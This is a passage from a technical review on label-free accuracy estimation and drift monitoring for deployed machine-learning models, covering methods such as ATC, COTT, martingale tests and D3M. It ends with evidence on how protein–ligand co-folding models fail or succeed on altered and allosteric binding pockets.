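| CIFAR-10, blurred or otherwise altered | 9.1 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.5 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of familiar object | 31.4 | 30.5 | 23.4 | 16.6 | 10.5 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 1.5 | 1.0 | 8.7 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

COTT has the lowest error on the three image datasets. It does worse than plain average confidence on CivilComments, where the mix of labels differs between the familiar and new data. All the methods have large errors when the new data contain unfamiliar kinds of a familiar class, such as huskies when all the dogs in the training data were golden retrievers.

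### The same data can fit two accuracies

Without correct answers, no method can estimate accuracy correctly for every shift. For example, suppose a hypothetical clinic's model labels patients ill if they cough and healthy if they don't. In the familiar data, 60 of 100 patients cough, compared with 80 of 100 in the new data. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

| Patients | Familiar data | More coughing patients referred | Outbreak |
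|---|---|---|---|
| Cough, ill | 36 | 48 | 72 |
| Cough, healthy | 24 | 32 | 8 |
| No cough, healthy | 36 | 18 | 12 |
| No cough, ill | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Model's accuracy | 72% | 66% | 84% |

Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict which patients are ill, and the share of patients who cough rises to 80 out of 100. In one case, other doctors refer more coughing patients, who are as likely to be ill as before. This is called covariate shift. In another, an outbreak doubles the share of ill patients from 40% to 80%, while ill and healthy people each cough as often as before. This is called label shift. Without labels, the clinic has the same data in both cases, and the model makes the same predictions. Any method that uses only these data and the original data must give the same accuracy estimate in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

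Garg and colleagues prove that, even with perfect knowledge of the labelled familiar data and the unlabelled new data, an evaluator can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only by adding assumptions strong enough to fix how likely each label is for each new input. Under covariate shift, the evaluator can reweight the familiar cases by how much more or less common each input has become, which gives an accuracy of 66% for the clinic. Under label shift, reweighting them by the change in each label's frequency gives 84%. Leest and colleagues note that performance estimators commonly assume covariate shift. This assumption can fail when a data fault and a real change in the population happen together, as they might at the streaming service with missing listening records.

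The four methods rely on different assumptions:

| Method | What must still hold on the new data |
|---|---|
| DoC | Confidence exceeds accuracy by the same amount |
| ATC | The share of cases above the old cut-off equals the accuracy |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Agreement and accuracy follow the same line |
| COTT | The labels occur in the same proportions, and the cost cut-off still matches the error |

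### How often the methods work

ODP-Bench, which Yu and colleagues published in October 2025, tests how well such methods work across many kinds of shift. It contains 1,444 trained models, 29 shifted datasets (27 of images and two of text) and ten methods. For each dataset, each method scores every model, and Yu and colleagues calculate the rank correlation between the scores and the models' true accuracies. A correlation of 1 means the method put the models in the right order, and −1 means it reversed them. They call a method effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeds 0.7.

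| Dataset and shift | ATC | DoC | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, altered photographs | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2, re-created collection | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
| iWildCam, new camera locations | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, tissue from other hospitals | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
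| Waterbirds, water birds on land | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert, ill women | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

Of the 29 datasets, agreement was effective on 20, ATC on 19, COTT on 18 and DoC on only 5. Artificially altered images, which most earlier studies used, were among the easiest, but some natural shifts were just as easy. Nearly every method worked on NICO++. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because a new background changes the image but hardly changes how the image relates to its label.

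The last three rows are the subpopulation datasets, where the test cases come from the group on which models do worst. At most one method was effective on each, and 12 of the 30 correlations were negative. The effective method was DoC on Waterbirds and, on CheXpert, a measure of how far apart a model's predicted classes are in its internal features. CelebA's test set has only 180 images, so each model's measured accuracy has a margin of error of up to 7 points. That error could weaken a correlation, but it can't explain one of −0.83.

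### Confidently wrong

COTT fails on CelebA because it assumes that the test labels have the same mix as the training labels. The test images all show blond men, while the training images show a mix of blond and other hair. When a model correctly labels more of the men as blond, its predictions move further from the training mix, and COTT estimates a lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to COT and COTT for this reason.

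The other methods don't use the mix of labels in this way, and Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains their failures. Most blond people in CelebA's training images are women, so models learn to use signs of a person's sex to predict hair colour, and they label blond men as "not blond" with high confidence. To check this, Yu and colleagues tested five methods on single categories of PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These categories are also subpopulations but have no strong misleading cue. The average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, so testing on a single group doesn't by itself make the methods fail.

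An invented example shows how ATC's estimate can move in the wrong direction. Suppose a misleading cue appears in 10% of validation cases. The model is wrong on half of those and right on everything else, so its accuracy is 95%. In the new data, the cue appears in 60% of cases, and accuracy falls to 70%.

If the model is less confident whenever the cue misleads it, the 5% of validation cases below the cut-off all come from the misleading group and make up half of it. This group grows from 10% of the validation data to 60% of the new data, so 30% of new cases fall below the cut-off, giving a correct accuracy estimate of 70%. But if the model is confident in every misleading case, the cases below the cut-off all come from the other group, which shrinks from 90% of the data to 40%. Only about 2% of new cases then fall below the cut-off, and the estimate rises to 98%.

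Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a simplified version of the favourable case, with one reliable feature and one misleading feature, however often the misleading feature points to the wrong class. The proof requires the reliable feature to keep the same range of values within each class. If that range shrinks and the values that most strongly indicate the class disappear, ATC overestimates accuracy.

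### Ranking models and estimating accuracy

A method can rank models perfectly and still estimate their accuracy poorly. If three models have true accuracies of 60, 70 and 80% and estimates of 85, 90 and 95%, the rank correlation is 1, but every estimate is at least 15 points too high. Conversely, estimates of 82, 81 and 80% for models with accuracies of 80, 81 and 82% have a rank correlation of −1 but are all within 2 points of the true values. Something similar may have happened on CivilComments, where COT had a correlation of −0.35 in ODP-Bench but an average error of only 1.2 points in tests by Lu and colleagues, which used different models.

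*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats ranking several models on one dataset and judging one model across several datasets as separate tasks. The hospital with a single classifier faces the second task, which ODP-Bench's correlations don't measure. On both tasks, the best scores in the paper's experiments combined confidence with how evenly the predictions were spread across the classes. The paper's preferred score, the nuclear norm, had limitations when some classes were much more common than others. It was effective on only 7 of ODP-Bench's 29 datasets.

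### Radar at sea

COT and COTT had the lowest correlations of all ten methods on CelebA, but very similar methods were the most accurate in a recent study of radar. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 71 recordings from a coastal radar in China. Echoes from waves can hide a ship or buoy, and they change with the weather. Zang and colleagues trained eight neural-network detectors, each on a single recording, and estimated the error of each on the other 70.

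A method could score well while missing the serious failures if most of the recordings had low error. To prevent this, Zang and colleagues grouped the results by the detector's true error, averaged them within each group, and weighted the groups equally. With two classes, this balanced error was 32.2 points for average confidence, 31.5 for DoC and 27.1 for ATC. It was 3.8 for a method that works like COT and 2.2 for a version with a cut-off, like COTT. The confidence-based methods were least accurate when the detector performed worst, which is when an operator most needs a warning. With five classes, the errors rose to 31 points or more for the confidence-based methods and 6.2 for the best method overall.

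These results depend on Zang and colleagues' assumption that the proportions of targets and empty sea stay about the same. The assumption is plausible here because the radar covered one area for less than three days, and two of the targets were fixed buoys. It would fail if a fleet of ships suddenly came into range, and the estimate could wrongly indicate that the detector was failing when only the traffic had changed.

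### Adding outside information

Other researchers try to rely less on the model's own output. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can rise even when predictions are consistently wrong. It aligns the predictions of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, with those of the model under test. This should help most when the two models make different mistakes. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains a separate program to predict accuracy from summaries of past shifts. This requires labelled examples of those shifts, and Garg and colleagues found that lessons from past shifts transfer imperfectly to new ones. On images of unfamiliar kinds of animal, a version of DoC fitted to shifts in familiar kinds misestimated accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 10.2 for ATC without any fitting.

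A small number of labels from the new data can improve the estimate. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, combined 20 to 100 labelled cases with 1,000 unlabelled ones. Their method uses the scores of several classifiers to estimate how likely each label is for every unlabelled case, then evaluates the classifiers against those estimates. In tests on health records, online comments, molecules and text, its errors were on average about a fifth of those from using the labelled cases alone. The labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same distribution, so old validation data can't replace new labels. At the invented clinic, about 12 of 20 coughing patients would be ill if referrals had changed and about 18 if there were an outbreak, so testing 20 would usually be enough to tell which had happened.

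## How are models in use monitored for harmful shift?

A model in use receives new cases every day, so an estimate of its accuracy soon goes out of date, and operators need checks they can repeat. Some checks test whether the inputs have changed, while others look for signs that accuracy has fallen. Input tests are older and simpler, but they also raise alarms over harmless changes.

### Comparing old inputs with new ones

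A two-sample test measures how different two batches of data are, then estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if both came from the same distribution. A common one, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), relies on a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two inputs are. For $n$ old inputs $x$ and $m$ new inputs $y$, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard estimate as

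$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i \neq i'} k(x_i,x_{i'})}{n(n-1)} + \frac{\sum_{j \neq j'} k(y_j,y_{j'})}{m(m-1)} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)}{nm}$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy is the average similarity among the old inputs, plus the average similarity among the new inputs, minus twice the average similarity between old and new inputs. If these averages are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, the result is 0.15. If the old and new inputs come from the same distribution, the result should be close to 0.

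To check whether a difference of 0.15 between two batches could be due to chance, a program pools the inputs, splits them at random into two batches of the original sizes, and recalculates the difference. If 12 of 1,000 random splits give 0.15 or more, the probability of such a large result by chance (the p-value) is about 1.3%, counting the original split as well. If an operator raises the alarm whenever the p-value is below 5%, about one in twenty tests will give a false alarm when the inputs haven't shifted.

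The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test depends on its kernel. *Failing Loudly* found that MMD did poorly on raw image pixels. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) therefore uses a neural network to learn part of the kernel from examples of old and new images.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, mix equal numbers of both, train the classifier on part of the mixture and test it on the rest. If the distributions are the same, it should be right about half the time. On $n$ held-out inputs, chance alone gives its accuracy a standard error of

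$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4n}}$$

With 400 inputs, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 56% is 2.4 standard errors above chance. If nothing had changed, an accuracy at least that high would occur less than 1% of the time.

A real change can also go undetected. If the classifier's true accuracy is 56% and the test's false-alarm rate is 5%, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a 78% chance of detecting the change with 400 held-out inputs, but only 33% with 100. Holding out more inputs leaves fewer for training, which may make the classifier less accurate.

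*Failing Loudly* compared several tests on two image collections with simulated changes, such as noise, rotation and missing classes. The table shows the share of these changes each test detected for a given number of new images.

| Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the model's output probabilities, class by class | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
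| Classifier of old and new images | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall needs only the outputs of the model already in use. With 1,000 images, it detected 84% of changes that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected one in ten.

### Why a detected change may not matter

With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. If a classifier can tell old inputs from new ones 51% of the time, its accuracy is 0.4 standard errors above chance on 400 inputs and 4 standard errors above chance on 40,000, even though the size of the change is the same.

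Two of the changes that the tests in *Failing Loudly* detected did no noticeable harm to the model's accuracy. The first was in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, whose official training and test sets differed significantly. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes, which tilted slightly to the right in the training set and were more open in the test set. In the second, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones showed them from the other. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) proposes testing whether two distributions are close enough, instead of whether they are identical, but the acceptable difference still depends on the model.

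*Failing Loudly* suggests a more direct check, in which an expert labels the inputs that the classifier most confidently identifies as new and the operator measures the model's accuracy on them. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs. Because these are the most unusual inputs, accuracy on them may be lower than on the whole batch.

### Window size and delay

Operators often group incoming cases into windows and test each window when it is full. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested this approach on aerial photographs. They trained three networks on one collection and applied them to two others, AID and UCMerced.

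| Network | Before AID | On AID | Before UCMerced | On UCMerced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 88.2% | 98.2% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7% | 91.0% | 98.4% | 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% | 93.3% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

The "before" accuracies differ because each comparison uses only the classes that the two collections share. Detectors in two open-source libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, then compared windows of 16, 32 or 64 new photographs with the old ones. Larger windows generally led to more detections. When ResNet-18 was given photographs from UCMerced, the Cramér–von Mises test detected the change consistently even with 16 photographs, while a test based on the Hellinger distance needed many more. Results varied with the network and the collection. The detection rate counts only windows of changed data, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

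The delay before an alarm includes the time to fill the window and the time to run the test. A drone that takes one photograph a second needs 64 seconds to fill the largest window. If the change begins halfway through, the photographs taken before it dilute its effect. Almansour and Tonguz measured only the computing time, which depended on the software as well as the method. For example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML.

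Detectors that check one input at a time don't need a window of inputs. Six of them took 0.1 to 4 milliseconds per photograph, but their AUROCs were only 0.71 to 0.77.

### Testing again and again

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every week on fresh data, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year:

$$1 - 0.95^{52} = 0.93$$

Cutting the rate to 0.1% per test would lower the yearly risk to about 5%, but each test would miss more real changes, and the risk would keep growing in later years. Sequential methods instead limit the total risk, however long the monitoring lasts.

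Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use a sequential method called a conformal test martingale, which works like a series of bets:

1. A program scores how strange each new case is, for example by the model's error on it.
2. It ranks this score among the earlier ones and turns the rank into a p-value between 0 and 1, with low values for strange cases. If nothing has changed, every value is equally likely.
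3. It starts with a capital of 1 and bets on the next p-value. After each case, it multiplies the capital by $1+\epsilon(p-0.5)$, where $\epsilon$ is −1 for a bet on low values, 1 for a bet on high values and 0 for no bet.
4. It raises an alarm when the capital reaches a threshold, such as 100.

If nothing has changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The probability that the capital ever reaches $c$ is then at most $1/c$, or 1% for a threshold of 100. After a change, the capital can grow quickly. A bet on low values multiplies it by 1.4 when $p$ is 0.1, so 14 such cases in a row raise it from 1 to more than 100.

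Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched to red wines. The median delay before an alarm was 55 red wines for a neural network and 156 for support vector regression. When the score used for the alarm ignored whether predictions were too high or too low, the delays rose to 88 and 720. Distance to the nearest training wine was the fastest score, with a delay of 29. It requires no quality ratings, but it would also respond to a harmless change.

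The capital tends to shrink while there is no shift. If it has fallen to 0.001, it must grow 100,000-fold to reach a threshold of 100. A variant called CUSUM measures growth from the lowest earlier value, so a 100-fold rise is enough. Its guarantee is weaker because a false alarm will probably come eventually, although with a threshold of $c$ the average wait for one is at least $c$ cases. Vovk and colleagues therefore used a threshold of 10,000 for CUSUM.

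Another drawback of ranking each case among all earlier ones is that cases from after a change join the comparison group, so later ones no longer look strange. In one of the wine runs, the capital stopped growing for this reason. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) keeps the comparison group fixed and calculates the exact probability of each new rank given the ranks before it.

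*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to ignore mild changes in the inputs. It uses two martingales, one of which monitors only the inputs. When that one detects a change, the other starts to give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, and raises an alarm only if the model's errors still look unusual.

| Inputs have changed | Errors are unusual after reweighting | Likely cause |
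|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Mild covariate shift |
| Yes | Yes | Covariate shift too extreme to correct |
| No | Yes | Concept shift |

In a test on data from a medical spending survey, the model gave each prediction a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges still met this target after a simulated change in the inputs. An ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but the reweighted one did not.

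For harmful concept shifts, Prinster and colleagues compared their method, WATCH, with an earlier one by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks errors directly. With false alarms limited to 1% for both, WATCH detected the shift after an average of 116 cases on the spending survey and 173 on data about superconductors, while the earlier method took 537 and 803. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tracks average error and raises an alarm only when that error rises too far above its normal level. The main obstacle to using WATCH in practice is that it needs the correct answer for each case, which may arrive months later.

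### Looking for disagreement

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that doesn't require correct answers for the new cases. It uses a model whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs for each input. Sampling from this range produces many alternative sets of predictions that are all compatible with the training data.

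The program draws batches of familiar cases. For each batch, it measures how often each alternative disagrees with the deployed model and records the highest rate. It then does the same for a batch of new cases. Suppose the highest rate is below 12% in nine out of ten familiar batches. Setting the alarm threshold at 12% then gives a false-alarm rate of about 10%, and a rate of 20% in the new batch raises an alarm.

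The table shows how often three methods detected a change known to lower accuracy. Detectron, an earlier method, trains models to disagree on the new cases.

| Data | New cases | D3M | Detectron | Classifier of old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records, other hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% | 15% |
| | 50 | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10.1, re-created photographs | 10 | 40% | 37% | 3% |
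| | 50 | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Camelyon17, tissue from other hospitals | 10 | 89% | 97% | 11% |
| | 50 | 99% | 96% | 59% |

Unlike Detectron, D3M needs neither the training data nor further training once the model is in use, a practical advantage when the data are private medical records. But it is not clearly better at detecting harmful shift, and its results were erratic. With data from 20 heart patients, it detected the change 25% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across ten runs. Like other methods based on agreement, it can miss an error that all the alternative models share.

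### Tests on hospital records

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues also tested D3M on records from general internal medicine wards, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and applied it to data from each later half-year. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the comparison methods did.

They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients of other ages. Performance fell clearly when the share was large, and every method compared detected the change, so a simple test for changed inputs would have been enough. The results over time are better evidence for D3M, because staff may ignore a monitor that raises frequent false alarms. Both experiments used past records, so they don't show how doctors would respond to the alarms.

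### A monitor for table models

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen and colleagues built a related monitor, CALD, for models that make predictions about tables. These models learn from millions of artificial tables. Given labelled rows as examples, they then predict the labels of new rows without further training. Since the same model serves many tasks, retraining it for each one is impractical.

CALD briefly adjusts the last part of a copy of the model to make it label a set of familiar rows correctly while contradicting the original model's predictions on a batch of new rows. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, these aims conflict, and the loss on the familiar rows stays high. If the new rows are very different, the copy can change its predictions on them without affecting the familiar rows, so the loss falls further. An unusually low loss therefore triggers the alarm.

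In the main experiments, each batch had 128 rows, and 50 batches of familiar data set the alarm threshold. Averaging the published rates over the seven benign and seven harmful shifts gives:

| Monitor | No alarm on benign shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with the model TabICL | 57% | 95% |
| CALD with the model TabPFN | 47% | 77% |
| Highest class probability | 45% | 95% |
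| GradOrth, based on the model's gradients | 64% | 76% |
| MMD | 17% | 94% |

With TabICL, CALD has the best balance, but its lead over the simplest detector, the highest class probability, is modest. Its averages also combine very different results across datasets. It raised no alarm on any batch of the Adult Income data, where accuracy rose, but raised one on at least 98% of batches from a bank's marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points.

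Among the harmful shifts, CALD's results on the two medical datasets were mixed. On Camelyon17, accuracy fell by 8.9 points, and CALD detected the change in every batch with TabICL but in only 19% of batches with TabPFN. On the heart disease records, accuracy fell by 15.6 points, and CALD detected the change in 71% of batches with either model.

An experiment with artificial data helps explain the false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues placed one class of points on each side of a line. Sliding the points along the line changes the inputs but leaves every point on the correct side, so the shift is benign. CALD barely responded when the points moved by 0.7 standard deviations, but raised alarms when they moved by 2.1 or 7.1. Accuracy changes only if more or fewer cases fall where the model makes mistakes, but CALD also responds to movement elsewhere.

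In theory, CALD's false-alarm rate on unchanged data is at most 5% plus 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee doesn't cover the main results, because the researchers used examples of the shifted data to choose a setting for each dataset. A fixed setting gave similar average detection and kept false alarms close to the limit. CALD can't detect a pure concept shift, because it has no correct answers for the new rows.

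### Separating population changes from data faults

An operator can't tell from an alarm whether to retrain the model or repair the data. Leest and colleagues illustrate this with the streaming service that predicts which customers will leave. They simulated a real drop in listening, a fault that recorded zeros for half the customers, and both together. They then estimated, without new labels, the F1 score of the model's predictions that a customer will leave. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

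| What changed | Assume F1 is unchanged | Reweight old customers | Match new records to old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening fell | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting assumes that the customers have changed. Matching assumes that only the recorded values have changed, and gives each new record the label of an old one. Each method is accurate when its assumption holds, but when both changes happen together, each is less accurate than assuming nothing has changed.

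Leest and colleagues reproduce both changes on old, labelled data. Suppose the system's logs show that ages are missing for 60% of new customers. A program deletes ages from the old records at the same rate and fills the gaps as the live system does. It then reweights the old customers to match the new ones, using only columns that the fault didn't affect, and measures the model's performance on the result. In experiments with missing data on the streaming service, this combined method's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change. The combined method usually did best, but not on every dataset and measure.

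The program can also undo one simulated fault at a time to estimate which repair would help most. In week 6 of a twelve-week simulation with five faults, many customer profiles failed to load, but fixing this would have helped little. Correcting the payment categories would have helped most. In week 12, replacing outdated listening data would have lowered F1 because the model would have found fewer of the departing customers.

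These experiments used simulated faults, and most assumed that the operator had already identified every one. The method also depends on the old data containing the change that matters. In week 8, even without the simulated faults, the share of customers leaving nearly doubled and the model's performance dropped sharply. The estimate did not show the drop, and the labels that would have revealed it took 37 days to arrive.

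## Why can similar cases fail and distant ones succeed?

Average accuracy usually falls as cases become less like the training data, but individual cases don't always follow this trend. Co-folding models fail on some complexes that are nearly identical to a training example and succeed on some whose ligands resemble nothing in the training data. Neither kind of exception can be predicted from a similarity score.

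### Pockets that should no longer bind

ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, binds in a pocket of the enzyme CDK2. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered the 11 amino acids that hold ATP in place, then ran AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom on the new sequences. All four models had trained on the original complex. The researchers also simulated the physical forces in each version of the pocket to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

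| New amino acids in the pocket | Simulated chance that ATP is bound | What the models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None (original protein) | 61% | All four found the right pose or came close |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | All four kept much the same pose |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | Two kept ATP inside the pocket, and the others moved it only partly |
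| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | All four kept ATP in the pocket |

The last two rows are clear failures, and in several of those predictions atoms overlapped. The glycine row is weaker evidence of failure because ATP can still touch the protein's backbone there, and its simulated chance of binding falls by only a third. A model that leaves ATP in place may therefore be right.

CDK2 has 298 amino acids, so each altered version is still 96% identical to the original. Pocket coverage doesn't change, because it counts matching positions regardless of which amino acids occupy them. The models' inputs barely change either. Masters and colleagues point out that a database search with the altered sequence will very likely return the same related proteins, and most co-folding models rely heavily on the alignment of those proteins.

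Recall of one famous complex can't fully explain the results. The researchers repeated the test on the enzyme MEK1 with an inhibitor. None of the models had trained on this complex, which has a SuCOS–pocket similarity of 46. Three of the four models placed the inhibitor correctly, then kept it in nearly the same pose through all three alterations. The reported simulations don't include MEK1, so the claim that its inhibitor should leave is based on chemical reasoning.

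AlphaFold 3 behaved similarly on CASF-2016, a standard set of 285 complexes. Among predictions with confidence above 80, it placed 78% of ligands correctly in the original proteins. After the alterations, it still placed 42 to 52% in the original pose. Masters and colleagues found no link between the number of training examples and how much the alterations changed a prediction.

### Ligands in the wrong pocket

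Many proteins have a main binding site for their natural partner and an allosteric site elsewhere, where another molecule can bind and change the protein's activity. *Co-folding, the future of docking* (Nittinger, Yoluk and colleagues, 2025) tested three co-folding methods on 17 sets of ligands for both kinds of site. The methods placed the main-site ligands well, but they generally put the allosteric ligands in the main site too. Walters repeated the test with Boltz-1, which placed most allosteric ligands more than 10 Å from their true positions. *Redoing the Boltz-1 Analysis of Orthosteric and Allosteric Ligand Cofolding with Boltz-2* found largely the same results.

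All these structures were public before 2021, so the models had probably trained on them. If so, the nearest training case was the test case itself, and the predictions were still wrong. Walters suggests that the many training structures with a ligand in the main site outweigh the few with one in the allosteric site. A score based only on the nearest training case does not detect this imbalance because it does not count the training cases with a different answer.

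Other errors fit that explanation. Dobles and colleagues describe an inhibitor of the coronavirus main protease that both Pearl and Boltz-2 put in the wrong part of the active site, where other inhibitors sit in the training structures. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) reports a false second pose for the same MEK1 complex that Masters and colleagues used. The paper tentatively attributes this pose to the training structures of MEK1 with ATP-like molecules in the pocket.

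The bias can be hard to override. Obendorf, Doering and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models*, tested four models on zovegalisib, which binds to an allosteric pocket of the enzyme PI3Kα. Every model put the molecule in the ATP site, about 16 Å away, even when the researchers blocked that site or specified contacts in the correct pocket. Their study included only this one allosteric complex, but Parikh, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI reveals the allosteric blind spot in protein-ligand binding predictions*, found the same weakness in five models and far more complexes. The table shows how often AlphaFold 3 came within 2 Å of the true pose.

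| Comparison | Main site | Allosteric site |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins, best of 25 poses | 82% | 29% |
| All proteins, average error over 25 poses | 58% | 14% |
| Kinases only, best pose | 79% | 26% |

Kinases are a single family of enzymes, so the last row rules out a difference in protein families as the cause. Parikh and colleagues think part of the problem is that allosteric sites vary more and hold their ligands in a less sharply defined position. The success rate was 20 to 30% for allosteric sites with at most five structures in the PDB, and 45 to 52% for those with more than 40. They argue that more examples help but can't close the gap, since main sites with far fewer examples do better.

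That argument leaves out the competition between sites. A protein with 40 allosteric structures may have hundreds with a ligand in the main site. The top group also included only ten allosteric sites. A fairer test would compare allosteric sites on proteins whose main sites also have few structures. Extra training does help in some cases. *Fine-Tuning DiffDock‑L for Allosteric Kinase Docking* reports that retrained versions of an older docking model beat AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 on one type of allosteric kinase inhibitor.

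### Small chemical changes with large effects

Chemists speak of an activity cliff when two very similar molecules differ greatly in how strongly they act on a protein. One measure of its steepness is

$$\frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{1 - s}$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the potencies on a logarithmic scale and $s$ is the similarity of the two molecules. If one molecule is 100 times as potent as the other, the numerator is 2. The steepness is 4 at a similarity of 0.5 and 20 at a similarity of 0.9. A model that copies the potency of the nearest training molecule would be wrong by a factor of 100 in both cases, and a similarity threshold of 0.8 would catch only one of them.

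Masters and colleagues simulated a change of this kind, estimating binding instead of measuring potency. Glucose binds to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase through hydrogen bonds. They added methyl groups (one carbon and three hydrogens) to the sugar one at a time. Each methyl group removes a hydrogen bond donor and takes up space. The simulated chance of binding was 91% for glucose, 81% with one methyl group, 6% with two and 0% with three or more, so the second methyl group cut the odds about 70-fold.

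None of the four co-folding models reproduced this cliff. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the sugar out gradually, and Boltz-1 left it close to the pocket even with every methyl group in place. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues consider Chai-1's response the expected one, but in their own simulation the sugar with one methyl group was still bound 81% of the time.

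### Unfamiliar ligands in a familiar protein

The best evidence of success on dissimilar ligands comes from Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein and a target for antiviral drugs. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) used 551 unpublished structures of Mac1 with different ligands, 489 of them clear enough to score. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their positions in those structures, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and the conventional docking program DOCK3.7 placed 40%.

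For each ligand, Kim and colleagues found the most similar one available before the training cut-off. The fingerprint similarity for most of these pairs was around 0.35 or 0.2, compared with about 0.25 for random pairs of molecules. AlphaFold 3's error had no meaningful correlation with similarity, and the model placed some of the least similar ligands within 1 Å.

But the protein itself wasn't new. Up to 326 of the group's earlier Mac1 ligands were public before the training cut-offs, and all the new ligands bind in the same active site. Most belong to four chemical groups, and many make the same contacts with the protein. Their SuCOS–pocket similarity to the training data may therefore be high, although Kim and colleagues don't report it. Few ligands had a fingerprint similarity above 0.4, so the test also provides little evidence on whether predictions are better for closer ligands. On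 the other hand, Boltz-2 did worse than the other two models, even though it had a later cut-off and could have trained on more Mac1 structures. We wouldn't expect that if the models were simply recalling their training data.

The models also missed rare movements of the protein. In 19 structures, the backbone had twisted near the ligand. AlphaFold 3 predicted four of these twists and wrongly predicted a twist in eight other structures. In another 20 structures, a loop had moved by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these movements. It still often placed the ligand correctly, and Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn typical contacts more than physics. Obendorf and colleagues found something similar in the enzyme LRRK2. When the models got the overall fold right, they placed the ligand within 1.3 Å, but only AlphaFold 3 with specially chosen inputs reproduced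 a new orientation of a nearby amino acid. A chemist designing a ligand around the pocket's new shape would count many of these predictions as failures, even though the ligand is in the right place.

Predicting where a binding molecule sits on a protein is also easier than recognising which molecules bind. Kim and colleagues used molecules that docking programs had selected for three other proteins and laboratories had then tested. The table gives the AUROC for separating binders from non-binders.

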